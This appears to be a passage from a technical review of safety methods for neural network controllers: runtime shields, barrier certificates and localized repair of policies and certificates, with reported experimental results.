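A *shield* checks the controller's choice at every step and blocks actions that are too risky. In the railway, a shield that blocks the unfinished line at s2 and s3 reduces the accident probability to zero, while a shield at s2 alone leaves it at 0.05. A ranking adds little if a complete shield is practical. It becomes useful when each intervention has a drawback, or when engineers can check only a few states.

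Rieder and colleagues build shields from computed risks instead of attribution scores. Their shield permits all actions below a chosen risk threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it permits only the least risky one, so it can't always prevent a violation. On a three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield's table had a size of 232,216. The decision tree that sorts states by risk had 57 nodes, and the trees that explain the permitted actions averaged about 45. Computing the shield took 50 seconds. The experiments did not measure how many violations the shields prevented.

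Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small environments with discrete states. They also describe verifiers that list all input regions where a network picks an unsafe action. Such a list can locate risky decisions without a ranking, but these verifiers check one step at a time, so they would miss a choice like the one at s1.

### Repairing a policy and its certificate locally

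Some controllers come with a proof of safety called a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is at most 0 in all initial states and positive in all unsafe ones. From every state x that is not unsafe, the next state x′ must satisfy B(x′) ≤ λ · B(x) for a fixed λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at most 0 throughout any run that starts in an initial state, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

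A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the obstacle and change the certificate only there. They first recompute the last layer of the certificate's network. If that fails, they also adjust the policy inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both the certificate and the policy there. Finally, they check runs that enter or leave the box, so that the repair can't move the violation outside it.

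The method succeeded on four control tasks with five new obstacles each, and reduced the average reward by 16.2%. Lv and colleagues report that it was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining from scratch, but this average covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. In all other cases, retraining did not finish within two hours.

They also compared the repair with a shield over 200 runs. On one task with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds in total, and 97% of runs succeeded. With the repair, the total was 96 seconds, including the time to make the repair, and all runs succeeded. A single repair can therefore take less time than repeated interventions when an obstacle stays in place.

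The size of the box affects whether a repair is possible and how long it takes. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the standard box took 11.9 seconds to repair. A box scaled to 60% was too small for a repair, and one scaled to 140% required local retraining, which took 402.5 seconds. Here, sensors detect the obstacle, which determines where to put the box. If the fault lies in the policy itself, a ranking could supply the location instead, provided the top-ranked states are close together.

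Fine-tuning the whole network offers less control. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out that methods for repairing behaviour over many steps generally rely on fine-tuning, so they cannot guarantee that the repair makes progress or finishes. If verification has identified the inputs where the output must change, a repair can impose the required outputs as explicit constraints. A tested ranking could help choose those inputs, but the engineer still has to verify the complete controller after the repair.
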